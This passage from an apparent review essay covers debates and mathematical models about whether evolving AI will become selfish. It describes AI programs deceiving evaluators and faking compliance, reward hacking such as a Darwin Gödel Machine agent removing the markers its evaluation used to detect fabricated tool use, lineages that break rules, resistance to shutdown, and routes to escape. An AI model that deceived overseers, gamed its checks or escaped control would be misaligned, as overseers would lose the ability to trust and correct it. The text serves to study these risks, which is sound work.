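Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of a "semantic shift" because he uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that AI is subject to natural selection, then bases his predictions on what blind selection has produced in the wild. Domesticated animals also meet Lewontin's conditions, since they vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring. Yet breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural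 and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. The two philosophers agree that the difference does not affect whether a population evolves, but they think it is decisive for whether selfishness evolves.

This objection succeeds against any argument that infers selfish AI from Lewontin's conditions alone. But domesticated AI could still be dangerous, and Boudry and Friederich do not claim otherwise. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal AI while keeping full control over which systems it copied.

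When they wrote, AI was clearly domesticated by their standard. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) reports that AI systems now play a substantial and growing part in designing their successors. But it predicts that people will still control reproduction, at least initially, because they will decide which systems receive computing resources.

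People can control which programs reproduce, however, without controlling which traits spread. Ofria decided which mutants in Avida to delete, but his test still filled the population with organisms that stopped copying themselves while he measured them. Animal breeders have also changed their stock without meaning to, which Darwin called unconscious selection. People can select only for what they can observe. Hendrycks points out that people may adopt an AI that merely appears useful, and that trainers who reward answers they believe to be true also reward false answers that match their own mistakes. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI by its outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out through testing.

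Domestication keeps selfish traits out only if the people doing the selecting can detect those traits and have a reason to reject them. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that understands the selection criteria and hides its selfish aims. They argue that such an AI must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain how selfishness began. In a truly Darwinian version of this scenario, they add, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without provoking an effective response, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

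Ofria's organisms weaken the first answer, because they evaded a test without having any aims. They are weaker evidence against the second, because Ofria noticed the change and stopped it. But his fix required measuring every organism, which nobody can do with AI agents running on thousands of private machines.

### Whether competition erodes safety

Hendrycks supports the premise about competition with a short history of AI, in which developers gained performance at each step but lost some insight into their systems. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself, and it is much harder to work out why it chose a particular move. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned or predicted.

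In this history, opacity is a correlated trait, which developers did not want but which came with methods that worked better. The history is good evidence that competition can spread a trait nobody chose. It is weak evidence about selfishness, since a model can be impossible to interpret and still do as its users ask.

Competition has also made some technologies safer, as Hendrycks acknowledges. Passengers care about crashes, so airlines compete on their safety records. Boudry and Friederich recall that the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy, although some early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards. Strict regulation shaped both industries.

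These cases show that competition does not always make technology more dangerous, but AI may not follow the same pattern. An unsafe airline risks losing customers because crashes endanger its passengers and are hard to hide. An AI system may harm people who never bought it, or cause harm too gradually for buyers to notice, in which case its maker loses few customers. Boudry and Friederich concede two other differences: AI has so many uses that regulators may struggle to foresee how it will fail, and engineers understand it poorly compared with reactors and aircraft.

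The critics don't think AI's many uses or its opacity would favour selfishness. Many uses bring many kinds of testing, each of which is a selection pressure set by people. Breeders also improved crops and livestock for centuries without knowing how heredity worked. That comparison is less reassuring about other harms, since by the critics' own account breeding often made potatoes poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

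The premise about competition would lose support if companies that invested heavily in safety gained customers as fast as comparable companies that did not. Repeated cases of companies dropping a safeguard after a rival dropped it and prospered would support the premise.

### Whether selection favours selfishness

Natural selection has also produced sterile worker ants and vampire bats that feed hungry neighbours, so anyone defending the third premise must explain why AI would not evolve similar behaviour towards people. Hendrycks argues that the main mechanisms behind cooperation would fail between AIs and humans or even work against humans.

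An animal can gain from reciprocity by helping another that will return the favour, or by earning a reputation for helpfulness. Reciprocity would give AIs a reason to help humans only as long as humans have something to offer. Hendrycks expects AIs far more capable than humans to gain little from cooperating with them, much as people rarely cooperate with ravens.

Kin selection can spread a gene for helping relatives because relatives often carry the same gene. The standard condition is Hamilton's rule, rb > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b the benefit to the recipient and c the cost to the helper. Hendrycks states the inequality incorrectly, but the conclusion follows from the correct version. Relatedness between an AI and a person is close to zero, so the condition fails for almost any cost. Relatedness between two copies of the same AI is close to one, which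 would favour AIs that help each other, possibly against people.

Group selection can favor cooperation because groups of cooperators can outcompete groups of cheats. It would favor mixed groups of humans and AIs only while the humans added something that an all-AI group lacked.

One objection is that more intelligent AIs might discover moral truths and act on them. Hendrycks replies that this objection holds only if such truths exist, they are good for humans, and AIs follow them instead of other considerations.

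These arguments concern AIs that no longer need people. At present, people pay for the computers, choose the products and can switch the AIs off, so reciprocity should still have some effect. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this situation by making the reproduction of AI depend on what humans give back. Behaviour that benefits humans slows an AI's immediate reproduction, but selection can still favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either alone. The premise about selfishness therefore needs the further assumption that AIs will come to depend much less on people than they do now.

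*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich and goes further. It predicts that AI will become submissive and sycophantic, the opposite of selfish, because people select it for usefulness. It warns that such AI will reinforce people's unrealistic beliefs and unhealthy emotions.

Hendrycks had already listed sycophancy among the traits that competition might favour, so the two papers predict the same behaviour but classify it differently. A chatbot that keeps its users by flattering them, and leaves them worse off, is selfish by Hendrycks's definition but servile in the everyday sense. Observing more sycophancy would therefore not settle which side is right.

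The covariance in the Price equation suggests a better test. Researchers could score many AI systems on how often they deceive users or resist being switched off, then record how widely people copied and adopted each one. If systems that scored higher on one of these traits spread faster than others of equal ability and price, the premise would hold for that trait in that market, regardless of what anyone had intended. Otherwise, selection would not be favouring the trait.

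### Dispositions, capabilities and harm without selfishness

Hammond and colleagues treat selfishness as one undesirable trait among many. They define selection pressures as forces that shape how systems evolve by influencing how they adapt to the demands of their environment. They distinguish these from competitive pressure. Two fixed trading programs, for example, may compete fiercely for years without either changing.

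They divide undesirable traits into dispositions, which resemble character traits, and capabilities. The two can depend on each other. For example, an agent might become more deceptive only after it gains the ability to deceive reliably.

Selfishness, aggression and spite could spread when people select agents for outperforming others rather than for their own results. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make its only rival lose 3. Doing so hurts the agent if selection depends on its own score, but improves its result by 2 points if selection depends on the difference between the two scores. A company that ranks its trading agents against one another could select for sabotage in this way, while one that judges each agent by its own profit would not.

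Models can also acquire vengefulness or self-serving ideas of fairness from the human writing and feedback used in their training. A model's hostile disposition alone is therefore not evidence that competition produced it. An investigator would have to show that the disposition became more common because agents with it spread faster.

Agents that exploit one another's weaknesses force one another to become more capable. Hammond and colleagues describe one experiment in which agents trained on a simple game of hide-and-seek developed sophisticated tool use and coordination, and another in which an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel. Once AI systems are in general use, the same process could continue without anyone directing it.

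Critics also cite early experiments in which populations built on different language models evolved different levels of cooperation under the same rules. The traits that selection favours may therefore depend on the model as well as on the competition.

Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao argued in 2026 that selfishness is not what makes evolving AI dangerous. Several results from digital evolution fit that view. A population can become harmful even if none of its members is selfish in the everyday sense. In the arithmetic market that charged for every token, accuracy collapsed though no agent needed to deceive anyone or seek power. A company that screened its agents only for those traits would have missed the decline. Exploitative members also do not always harm a population. In Tierra, a parasite helped more kinds of host survive.

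If this view is right, the comparison with domestication is less reassuring than it seems. Boudry and Friederich argue that breeding need not produce selfish AI, but breeding can cause harm without producing selfishness, as it did with poisonous potatoes.

Selfish traits could still make a hazard much harder to reverse. As Hendrycks observes, radiation from a damaged reactor spreads but does not plan ways around the people trying to contain it. An AI that resisted correction would also reduce the share of harmful copies that developers could repair, and in the takers' example that share determines whether the trait dies out.

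### AI outside human control

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about the ecosystem scenario. They expect that AIs competing for survival and resources over many generations, without human supervision, would come to seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. They cite a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army encloses millions of robots behind a wall, lets them fight for control of a factory, and allows only the winners to reproduce. They cannot rule out that someone might set up such a contest deliberately, or that human error might release AI into a feral state.

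The remaining disagreement is about how likely AI is to reach that state. Boudry and Friederich expect blind selection to matter less as intelligence grows. They think even AIs that had escaped human control would probably plan their own evolution, since superintelligent systems would have little reason to submit to a slow and wasteful process.

This is plausible for one system that redesigns itself without rivals, but less convincing for several systems competing for the same computers. Even if each planned its successors with great foresight, those that devoted more of their resources to copying themselves would become more common. Like Hardin's herders, they might all foresee a bad outcome and produce it anyway.

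## Mathematical models of AI lineages under selection

If AI systems come to design their successors, the outcome will depend both on what they design and on which designs people keep running. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, April 2026) adapts the equations of biological evolution to this case. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, November 2026) models copies of a single agent that all face the same risk at the same time. Both models are very simple, and neither uses data from deployed AI. They are useful mainly for showing which conditions must hold for a conclusion about selection to follow.

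### From random mutation to designed successors

Harris starts from the standard selection-mutation model of biology. Each possible genotype n has a fitness fₙ, and Qₙₘ is the probability that a parent of type m has offspring of type n. If y(t) lists how many individuals of each type exist in generation t, then

y(t + 1) = QF y(t)

Here F multiplies each type by its fitness, and Q then spreads the offspring across the types.

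Without mutation, mean fitness in this model cannot fall. Applying the Price equation to fitness itself gives a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem, after the geneticist Ronald Fisher:

Δ⟨f⟩ = Var(f) / ⟨f⟩

where ⟨f⟩ is the population's mean fitness. If 10% of a population has fitness 1.5 and the rest has fitness 1, the mean rises from 1.05 to about 1.07 in one generation. It keeps rising until only the fittest type is left. Most mutations are harmful, however, so with mutation the population settles where selection and mutation balance. That balance can favour slower but sturdier types, as in Avida's survival of the flattest.

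Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, whereas a program that designs its successor may write one very different from itself. Its descendants are also very unlikely to return to an earlier design, since the number of programs that fit in one terabyte is a 7 followed by about 2.4 trillion zeros. Harris therefore replaces the fixed set of genotypes with an infinite tree, in which each program is a point with branches leading to the successors it might design.

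People control fitness (F) in this model because they allocate the computing power, but they don't control which successors a program proposes (Q), because those follow mechanically from its code. The model therefore describes a breeder scenario, except that the animals design their own offspring.

The model also gives each program a fixed fitness, regardless of which other programs are running. It therefore cannot represent the takers in the worked example, which lowered every program's copying rate as they spread.

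### When fitness keeps rising

The tree alone does not make fitness rise. If every program designs only one successor, and each successor is slightly less fit than its parent, the population's fitness falls each generation because selection has no alternatives to act on.

A program's own fitness is also a poor guide to the success of its descendants. Harris measures that success with the lineage exponent,

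gₙ = lim Zₙ(t)^(1/t) as t → ∞

where Zₙ(t) is the number of descendants that one copy of program n has after t generations. The exponent is the lineage's long-run growth factor per generation. Suppose program X has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program Y has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. X's lineage is three times as large after one generation. After three generations Y's lineage is ahead, by four copies to three, and it goes on to take over. X has an exponent of 1 and Y has an exponent of 2.

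An offspring's exponent cannot be higher than its parent's, because the parent's descendants include all of the offspring's descendants. When all the exponents exist, any lineage with a lower exponent than the first program's shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

To guarantee high fitness, Harris adds conditions on what programs design. In the table, η (eta) is a fixed probability greater than zero, and f* is the upper limit on the fitness that the first program's descendants can reach.

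| Condition | What it requires of every program | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Mean fitness may rise, fall or fluctuate |
| η-preservation | A chance of at least η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself | The long-run geometric mean of fitness is at least ηf* |
| η-locking, f* finite | A chance of at least η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself | Mean fitness converges to f*, and almost all programs come close to it |
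| η-locking, no upper limit | The same | Mean fitness exceeds any given level at some time, but many programs may still have low fitness |

η-preservation gives a weak guarantee. If η is 0.1 and f* is 2, the floor is only 0.2. Locking gives a stronger result because exact copies of a program persist and multiply, however bad its other successors are. When fitness has an upper limit, locked copies, which by definition design nothing new, eventually make up almost the whole population.

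Without the upper limit, each new program can be so much fitter than the best locked copies that its offspring vastly outnumber everything that came before, including those copies. Suppose 10% of such a program's offspring are locked copies, 10% are a still fitter design and 80% are failures with fitness zero. If fitness grows fast enough from one design to the next, failures make up almost 80% of the population in every generation even though mean fitness grows without limit, so a developer who tracked only the mean would see steady progress.

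People decide how fitness is set, so they could impose an upper limit on it. They might use a test with a maximum score, or cap the computing power that any program's descendants receive.

Programs with high fitness are not necessarily good for people. Harris proves that the expected benefit to people settles at the benefit associated with f* if benefit varies smoothly with fitness and is bounded both above and below. The proof does not apply if a single bad program can do unlimited harm, because the harm from even a vanishing share of bad programs can then outweigh the benefit from all the others.

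### How selection can raise capability and deception together

Suppose human evaluators decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and a program can win more of it either by being useful or by misleading them. Harris gives each program a capability c and a deception strategy d, and adds their effects:

f(c, d) = f_C(c) + f_D(d)

The two traits also evolve independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. Under η-locking and with an upper limit on fitness, the population averages of f_C and f_D both converge to their highest reachable values. This is because total fitness converges to its maximum, which is the sum of the two separate maxima, so each part must converge to its own maximum.

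Suppose a program has a basic fitness of 1, high capability adds 0.5, and deception adds 0.3 when people judge the programs. Programs with each of the four combinations of these traits start out equally common and copy themselves exactly. The last two columns show the results when an objective task replaces human judgement and deception adds nothing.

| Program type | Fitness, human judgement | Share after 10 generations | Fitness, objective task | Share after 10 generations |
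|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable, honest | 1.0 | 0.2% | 1.0 | 0.9% |
| Less capable, deceptive | 1.3 | 3.2% | 1.0 | 0.9% |
| More capable, honest | 1.5 | 13.4% | 1.5 | 49.1% |
| More capable, deceptive | 1.8 | 83.1% | 1.5 | 49.1% |

Under human judgement, the share of capable programs rises from 50% to 97%, so the evaluators would have good reason to think their method was working. But the share of deceptive programs also rises, from 50% to 86%.

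The theorem gives the end point but not the speed. If 1% of capable programs are deceptive at the start and deception adds 0.3, deceptive programs make up half of the capable ones after about 25 generations. If deception adds only 0.01, this takes about 690 generations, which might give people time to notice.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that capability and deception are independent. If evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough to lower their fitness by more than 0.3 on average, the capable, honest type would be the fittest. The evaluators in the model never learn, and the programs never respond to them. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that selecting for capability does not eliminate deception when deception also raises fitness, even if capability raises it more.

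Raising penalties for breaking rules can favour programs that fake compliance over those that comply. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* includes a model in which evaluators reduce the copying of programs they judge to be self-serving, but are wrong 10% of the time. In a numerical example, complying with the rules reduces a program's growth by 10%, while faking compliance reduces it by 15% but always fools the evaluators. With a penalty that removes 10% of a program's copies, programs that ignore the rules grow fastest. At 30%, compliant programs grow fastest. At 90%, programs that fake compliance do, because evaluators wrongly penalise one compliant program in ten. Complying is the best strategy only for penalties between about 12% and 56%. If evaluators were still fooled by fake compliance but judged all other programs correctly, complying would be best at any penalty above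 10%, so in this example improving evaluation helps more than increasing penalties.

### Objective tasks and reward hacking

Harris tentatively concludes from the deception result that reproduction should depend on how well programs perform a well-defined computational task, not on human judgement of the programs or their descendants. Programs would then no longer gain extra copies by fooling people.

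This advice has a limit. In the example, deceptive programs stay at exactly half of the population under the objective task, because the new criterion stops selecting for deception but does not select against it. It therefore works best if people adopt it before deception is common. If deceiving people also used up resources and so lowered fitness by 0.1, honest programs would become more common, but about a third of the capable programs would still be deceptive after ten generations.

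Harris also acknowledges that programs could still engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test without doing what its designers wanted. The deception theorem suggests how serious this could be, because its proof does not depend on the evaluators being human. If f_D instead stands for what a program gains by exploiting a flaw in an automated scorer, the same proof shows that selection maximises both capability and exploitation of the flaw.

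Automated scoring has failed this way in practice, as when the GenProg candidate deleted the answer files. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, cite a similar case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents modify their own code. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect fabricated tool use.

The advice therefore replaces human gullibility with a different weakness, scoring programs that can be tricked. This may still be worthwhile, because engineers can inspect and repair a scoring program more easily than they can correct human gullibility, and a trick that fools one scorer may not work on another. But many things that people want from AI, such as honesty in an unfamiliar situation, are hard to turn into a computational task. Under selection on objective tasks alone, whether those traits survived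 would depend on chance or on their correlation with whatever the tasks measure.

### Why the best choice for one copy can end its lineage

In Harris's model, a program's fitness stays the same across generations. Brennan and colleagues consider an environment that rewards different behaviour at different times. A lineage consists of many copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy chooses between two actions, and the environment then rewards one action, the same one for all copies. Copies that chose the rewarded action leave m copies each, and the others leave none. The heritable trait is f, the share of copies that choose the first action.

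Suppose the environment rewards action A in 70% of generations and action B in 30%, at random, and each rewarded copy leaves two copies. A copy is most likely to reproduce if it always picks A, which succeeds 70% of the time. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies the first time the environment rewards B, which happens after 3.3 generations on average. Only 2.8% of such lineages survive ten generations.

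An average over many such lineages would hide the danger. After ten generations, more than 97% of the lineages are extinct, but the few survivors have each grown 1,024-fold, so the average number of copies still rises about 29-fold.

A lineage that divides its copies between the two actions always has some survivors. It grows by a factor of 2f when the environment rewards A and 2(1 − f) when it rewards B. Growth factors multiply over time, so the long-run growth rate is the average of their logarithms:

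G(f) = 0.7 ln(2f) + 0.3 ln(2(1 − f))

The derivative, 0.7/f − 0.3/(1 − f), is zero at f = 0.7, so the fastest-growing lineage picks each action as often as the environment rewards it. The next table shows lineages of 1,000 copies over ten generations. The environment rewards A in seven generations and B in the other three.

| Share of copies that pick A | Chance that a copy reproduces | Copies after ten generations |
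|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 70% | 58% | 2,277 |
| 80% | 62% | 1,718 |
| 90% | 66% | 490 |
| 100% | 70% | 0 |

Each copy's chance of reproducing keeps improving from top to bottom, but the lineage does worse beyond 70%. The order of the rewards makes no difference. Brennan and colleagues compare the result to Kelly betting, in which a gambler's wealth grows fastest when the gambler divides it among the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities.

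In this application of the model, A means completing a task and B means obeying a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. With the 70 to 30 rewards, 70% of the copies in the fastest-growing lineage break the rule in every generation, even when the environment rewards obeying it. No copy needs to plan this division or know about the others, and a tester who examined one copy could easily see only good conduct. But if the environment never rewards breaking the rule in some situation, the fastest-growing lineage has no rule-breakers in that situation, so consistent enforcement is very important.

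A test environment that rewards only completed tasks has the opposite effect. The lineage that always picks A grows fastest during testing, then dies out after release in the first generation that rewards good conduct. Until then, all its copies break the rule at every opportunity.

Brennan and colleagues also study agents that learn their mix of behaviors by counting past rewards. After people have rewarded such an agent for following a rule on 100 occasions, a test environment must reward breaking it on 100 occasions before half of the agent's copies break it. But an evaluator who checks one random copy on each test occasion will probably see a violation within the first 12 occasions. An agent that gives recent experience more weight can forget much faster. In one example, half of its copies break the rule after at most seven occasions that reward breaking it, however long people had rewarded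 following it.

Agents that search for improvements can reach a bad mix even sooner. Lo and Zhao model agents that generate several variants of themselves in each generation and keep the one that an evaluator rates best. If the evaluator favors the wrong mix, testing more variants moves the lineage to that mix faster but does not change the final error. In one simulation with a correct evaluator, agents that tested a single variant per generation and also learned took about six generations to recover 99% of the growth lost after a change in the environment, compared with about 145 for selection alone.

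Selection can eventually correct a mistaken evaluator if real outcomes decide which programs get copied and some lineage already has the right mix. The correction can be very slow when the error is small. Suppose most copies have settled on picking A 75% of the time, and one copy in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that picks it 70% of the time. If the second lineage is the better one, it grows only about 0.6% faster per generation, so it needs about 1,400 generations to reach half of the population.

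### Which assumptions real AI development breaks

The 70 to 30 result holds only if all copies face the same outcome. A platform's decision to ban a behaviour comes close to this because it affects every copy at once, whereas customers may judge their own copies separately. If each copy faced an independent outcome, a lineage that always picked A would grow by a factor of 1.4 in every generation and never die out, so the best choice for one copy would also be best for the lineage. If all copies shared the same outcome in half of the generations, the best share for A would be about 80%.

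The result also requires that unrewarded copies leave no successors. If copies that pick A when the environment rewards B still leave 30% as many copies as rewarded ones, always picking A is the best strategy under Brennan and colleagues' formula. Real failures are rarely total, since a developer who withdraws an agent usually keeps its files and can release it again.

Mixing protects a lineage only if its copies choose independently. Copies of one model that receive the same prompt often behave alike, and if they all make the same choice, they survive or die together. Even independent copies can all make the same choice by chance if there are few of them. If ten copies each pick A with 70% probability, all ten will pick A in about one generation in 35. Real agents may also have a third option, such as asking a person what to do.

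Common training methods may not produce the mix of actions that is best for the lineage. Brennan and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict which action the environment would reward, using its whole history of observations, and it came close to matching the reward frequencies. Other small networks, which learned by repeating their own rewarded actions, moved towards always choosing the action that was rewarded more often. That is best for a single copy but fatal for a lineage under shared risk. The experiments do not show whether large language models behave in the same way.

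Harris's model departs from current practice in other ways. Developers retire old systems, which breaks η-locking unless they keep running exact copies. The model leaves out AI systems' ability to communicate, form coalitions and adjust to the people who evaluate them. Its one-way tree excludes recombination, although developers routinely reuse code and can merge models. Merging could combine one lineage's capability with another's skill at fooling evaluators, even if no single lineage would have evolved both.

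## The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI

Boudry and Friederich agreed in 2025 that AI could be dangerous if it reproduced without human supervision, which left open how close it is to doing so. In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI and robotics researcher Luc Steels warned in *Evolvable AI*, an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. Boudry criticised the article in a PNAS commentary in July, and the three replied. Both sides want to prevent uncontrolled evolution of AI but disagree about whether today's methods are bringing it close.

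### What the April paper argues

The paper defines evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. A component might be an agent's prompt, its program code or its weights (the numbers a language model learns in training). Developers already use evolutionary search to improve prompts and models, and some agents reward or deploy themselves.

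The paper distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which they do not. A laboratory that tests a hundred prompts and writes new ones based on the best ten is a breeder. Agents that copied themselves from server to server and lasted only as long as they found computing power would form an ecosystem. According to Müller and colleagues, selfish copying in an ecosystem "reliably" leads programs to cheat, deceive, manipulate and live off one another, however simple the system.

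The paper bases this claim on biology and on decades of digital evolution, including Tierra. "Reliably" is too strong for the digital evidence. Parasites evolved in Tierra and Amoeba, but such parasites cannot arise in standard Avida, where each organism runs only its own code. In Avida's best-known case of apparent deception, organisms stopped copying themselves during Ofria's test. Ofria was deciding which mutants to delete, so the case is evidence about breeding rather than uncontrolled copying. The experiments support the narrower claim that uncontrolled copying tends to produce exploitation where one program can benefit from another's code or resources. AI agents that act on text written by other agents may well meet that condition.

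*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two reasons for expecting harm before AI reaches human-level intelligence. First, an organism can manipulate a more intelligent one, as the rabies virus manipulates mammals. Second, AI and people depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later divert resources that people need. The second reason assumes that nothing stops the system from spreading before then. Tierra's parasites ran short of hosts, and a self-copying AI would likewise stop spreading when it ran out of computers it could use.

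The paper focuses less on human-level intelligence than on the threshold of complexity at which evolution can keep producing greater complexity. Tierra never reached this threshold, since its programs became shorter and then stopped improving. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith had earlier developed a theory of "major transitions" in evolution, such as the joining of single cells into multicellular organisms, after which selection acts on a new kind of unit. The paper suggests that evolvable AI could be another such transition. This is its most speculative claim, and its argument about risk does not depend on it.

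### Why AI could evolve faster than organisms

A language model stores what it learns in training in its weights, so anyone who copies the weights also copies the learning, whereas an animal does not pass on learned skills through its genes. Agents can also pass on notes and revised instructions. In the Price equation, such improvement belongs to the transmission term, E(wΔz), which depends on how copies differ from their parents. Random mutation tends to make that term negative for useful traits because most mutations do damage, but learning could make it positive. If every program improved its success rate by two percentage points before copying itself, the average would rise by two points per generation even if all programs left the same number of copies.

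Developers can recombine two language models by merging their weights. In the simplest case, the two models started from the same base model and were then trained further on different skills, such as arithmetic and Japanese. Developers average the models' weights position by position. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in the arithmetic model and 0.48 in the Japanese model, the merged weight is 0.52. They can also add both changes to the base weight, which gives 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.54. Either method needs far less computing than training a new model, and the result often keeps much of both skills.

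Adapters make recombination even easier. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, often less than 1% of the model's size, that changes a model's behavior without changing its original weights. Developers can share an adapter by itself, attach it to another copy of the same base model, or combine it with other adapters.

Merging models by averaging their weights can change every weight, whereas recombination in Avida exchanged one stretch of code between two organisms and left the rest unchanged. Averaging usually works only for models with the same structure and a common ancestor, because otherwise weights in the same position have different functions in each model. If models paired at random and their averages replaced them, the variance of each weight would halve in every generation, leaving less variation for selection to act on. Merging therefore speeds up evolution only if further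 training or mutation keeps supplying new differences.

Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by taking up genes that quite different bacteria have already evolved. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the paper extends this to AI: a language model could predict which functions it needs to copy itself and survive, then find and add code for them without waiting for the right mutation.

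These mechanisms are real or plausible, but they are hard to reconcile with the paper's prediction of selfishness. The evidence for that prediction comes from blind copying over many generations, and learning and design would let AI skip many of those generations. In Boudry and Friederich's terms, the process becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of the changes. An AI that designed its own successors could still favour its own spread, either because it already had that aim or because selection among the designs favoured those that spread best. Faster change does not by itself make either of these more likely.

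### Whether many human selectors amount to blind selection

In their April paper, Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control over copying. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose weights its developer has published), alter it and pass it on. Users, hobbyists and competitors therefore influence which variants spread, and Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. They add that selection acts at several stages. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement and an attacker for offensive skill, and this later selection can bring selfish traits back.

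In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the essay he later condensed into his PNAS commentary, Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties without any central programme, often through unconscious choices. He thinks breeders' varied preferences make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type, just as dog lineages went in many directions. If criminals breed AI for attacks, or companies breed it to be addictive, the harm comes from human intentions, much as it does when tobacco companies design cigarettes.

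Boudry is right that having many human choosers is not the same as having none, but in what Darwin called unconscious selection, people choose which variants to keep without choosing all the traits that spread. *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals* includes in domestication the unintended traits that animals evolve because they breed in captivity.

Variety among selectors also protects against some traits better than others. If half of all users prefer blunt agents by 10% and the other half prefer polite ones by 10%, the preferences roughly cancel and neither trait takes over. But suppose a trait raises copying by only 2% among every group of users, perhaps because the agent encourages people to recommend it. It would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 232 generations, although no user had selected for it. So Boudry's argument works for traits on which people's preferences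 differ, but it does not rule out traits that help a variant spread whatever people want from it.

The paper also raises the question of who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more of its main drug. Boudry considers this way of talking redundant, because human tastes already explain the result. But people who breed an addictive product can be worse off for it, whether or not anyone calls the product selfish.

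### Whether the Darwin Gödel Machine is still breeding

The paper's most advanced example of a technique that is "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system for improving AI agents that write code. The system repeats a short cycle:

1. It selects a parent from an archive of coding agents.
2. A language model writes a changed version of that agent.
3. The system tests the new version on benchmarks to decide whether it works and does something interestingly new.

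Because the agents are themselves coding programs, a successful change can also make them better at producing the next change.

Boudry objects that people still decide what counts as success. The system scores its agents on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to repair, and on Polyglot, a set of coding problems. Those scores largely determine which agents become parents. No agent reproduces on its own outside the system.

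He is right by the definitions that separate Tierra from ordinary evolutionary algorithms. The fitness is imposed because the system's designers chose the benchmarks. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* likewise classifies experiments that evolve robots as models of artificial selection.

However, control over reproduction includes producing the variants, setting the standard by which they succeed, and making the copies. In Tierra, copying errors produced the variants, competition determined which ones succeeded, and the organisms copied themselves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI produces the variants, while people set the standard and run the software that keeps the copies. People have therefore given up one part of control. Giving up another would bring the system closer to an ecosystem, but nothing in the method makes that happen automatically.

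In their reply to Boudry's commentary, Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong even while people control it, rather than defending this example. The Darwin Gödel Machine itself illustrates their point. It was a breeder scenario, yet one of its agents earned a perfect score by tampering with the evaluation, which its designers did not want.

### Whether selecting for cognitive ability weakens control

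Farmers have bred animals and plants for traits such as fur colour, milk taste and maize size, none of which helps the organism escape control. According to the paper, people will probably select AI for cognitive ability, which would close the intelligence gap that lets people control it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, whereas breeding AI for intelligence would make it better at deceiving people.

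Boudry replies that greater ability does not bring a drive to dominate. After decades of improvement by programmers, chess computers play far better than any human, yet they are no harder to control. He thinks a drive to dominate has to come from explicit programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example supports his point about motives but is a poor guide to ability, because skill at chess doesn't help a program copy files or hide from an administrator. People select coding agents, however, for skill with files, networks and unfamiliar software, which a program needs to copy itself. Selection for usefulness could therefore make escape easier without making any agent inclined to escape.

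In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI leverage over people, especially when the AI can also act on its own. The AI could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including replication with heritable variation. They say this holds whether the deception evolved or came from training. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that deception in biology serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A moth with misleading wing patterns has no conscious plan, but its genes spread because the patterns work. He sees no such feedback for a deployed language model and considers its apparent deception an imitation of human writing. In his earlier essay, he says that AI companies retrain models that deceive, so deception currently lowers a model's chances of survival.

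Boudry explains where deception comes from, while the paper addresses what it could lead to. A model might learn from human writing alone to mislead people, and then mislead those who decide which models to keep. The deception would then affect how widely the model spreads, which is the feedback that Boudry says is missing. Retraining prevents this only when developers notice the deception.

Boudry concedes that judging complex AI only by its outward behaviour, as the authors expect people to do, carries some risk, but he notes that dog breeders worked the same way. However, people need more assurance when a single failure can do more harm. Dog breeders never needed to be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in a million uses. To reach that confidence, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure, under conditions that match real use.

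### How near the ecosystem scenario is

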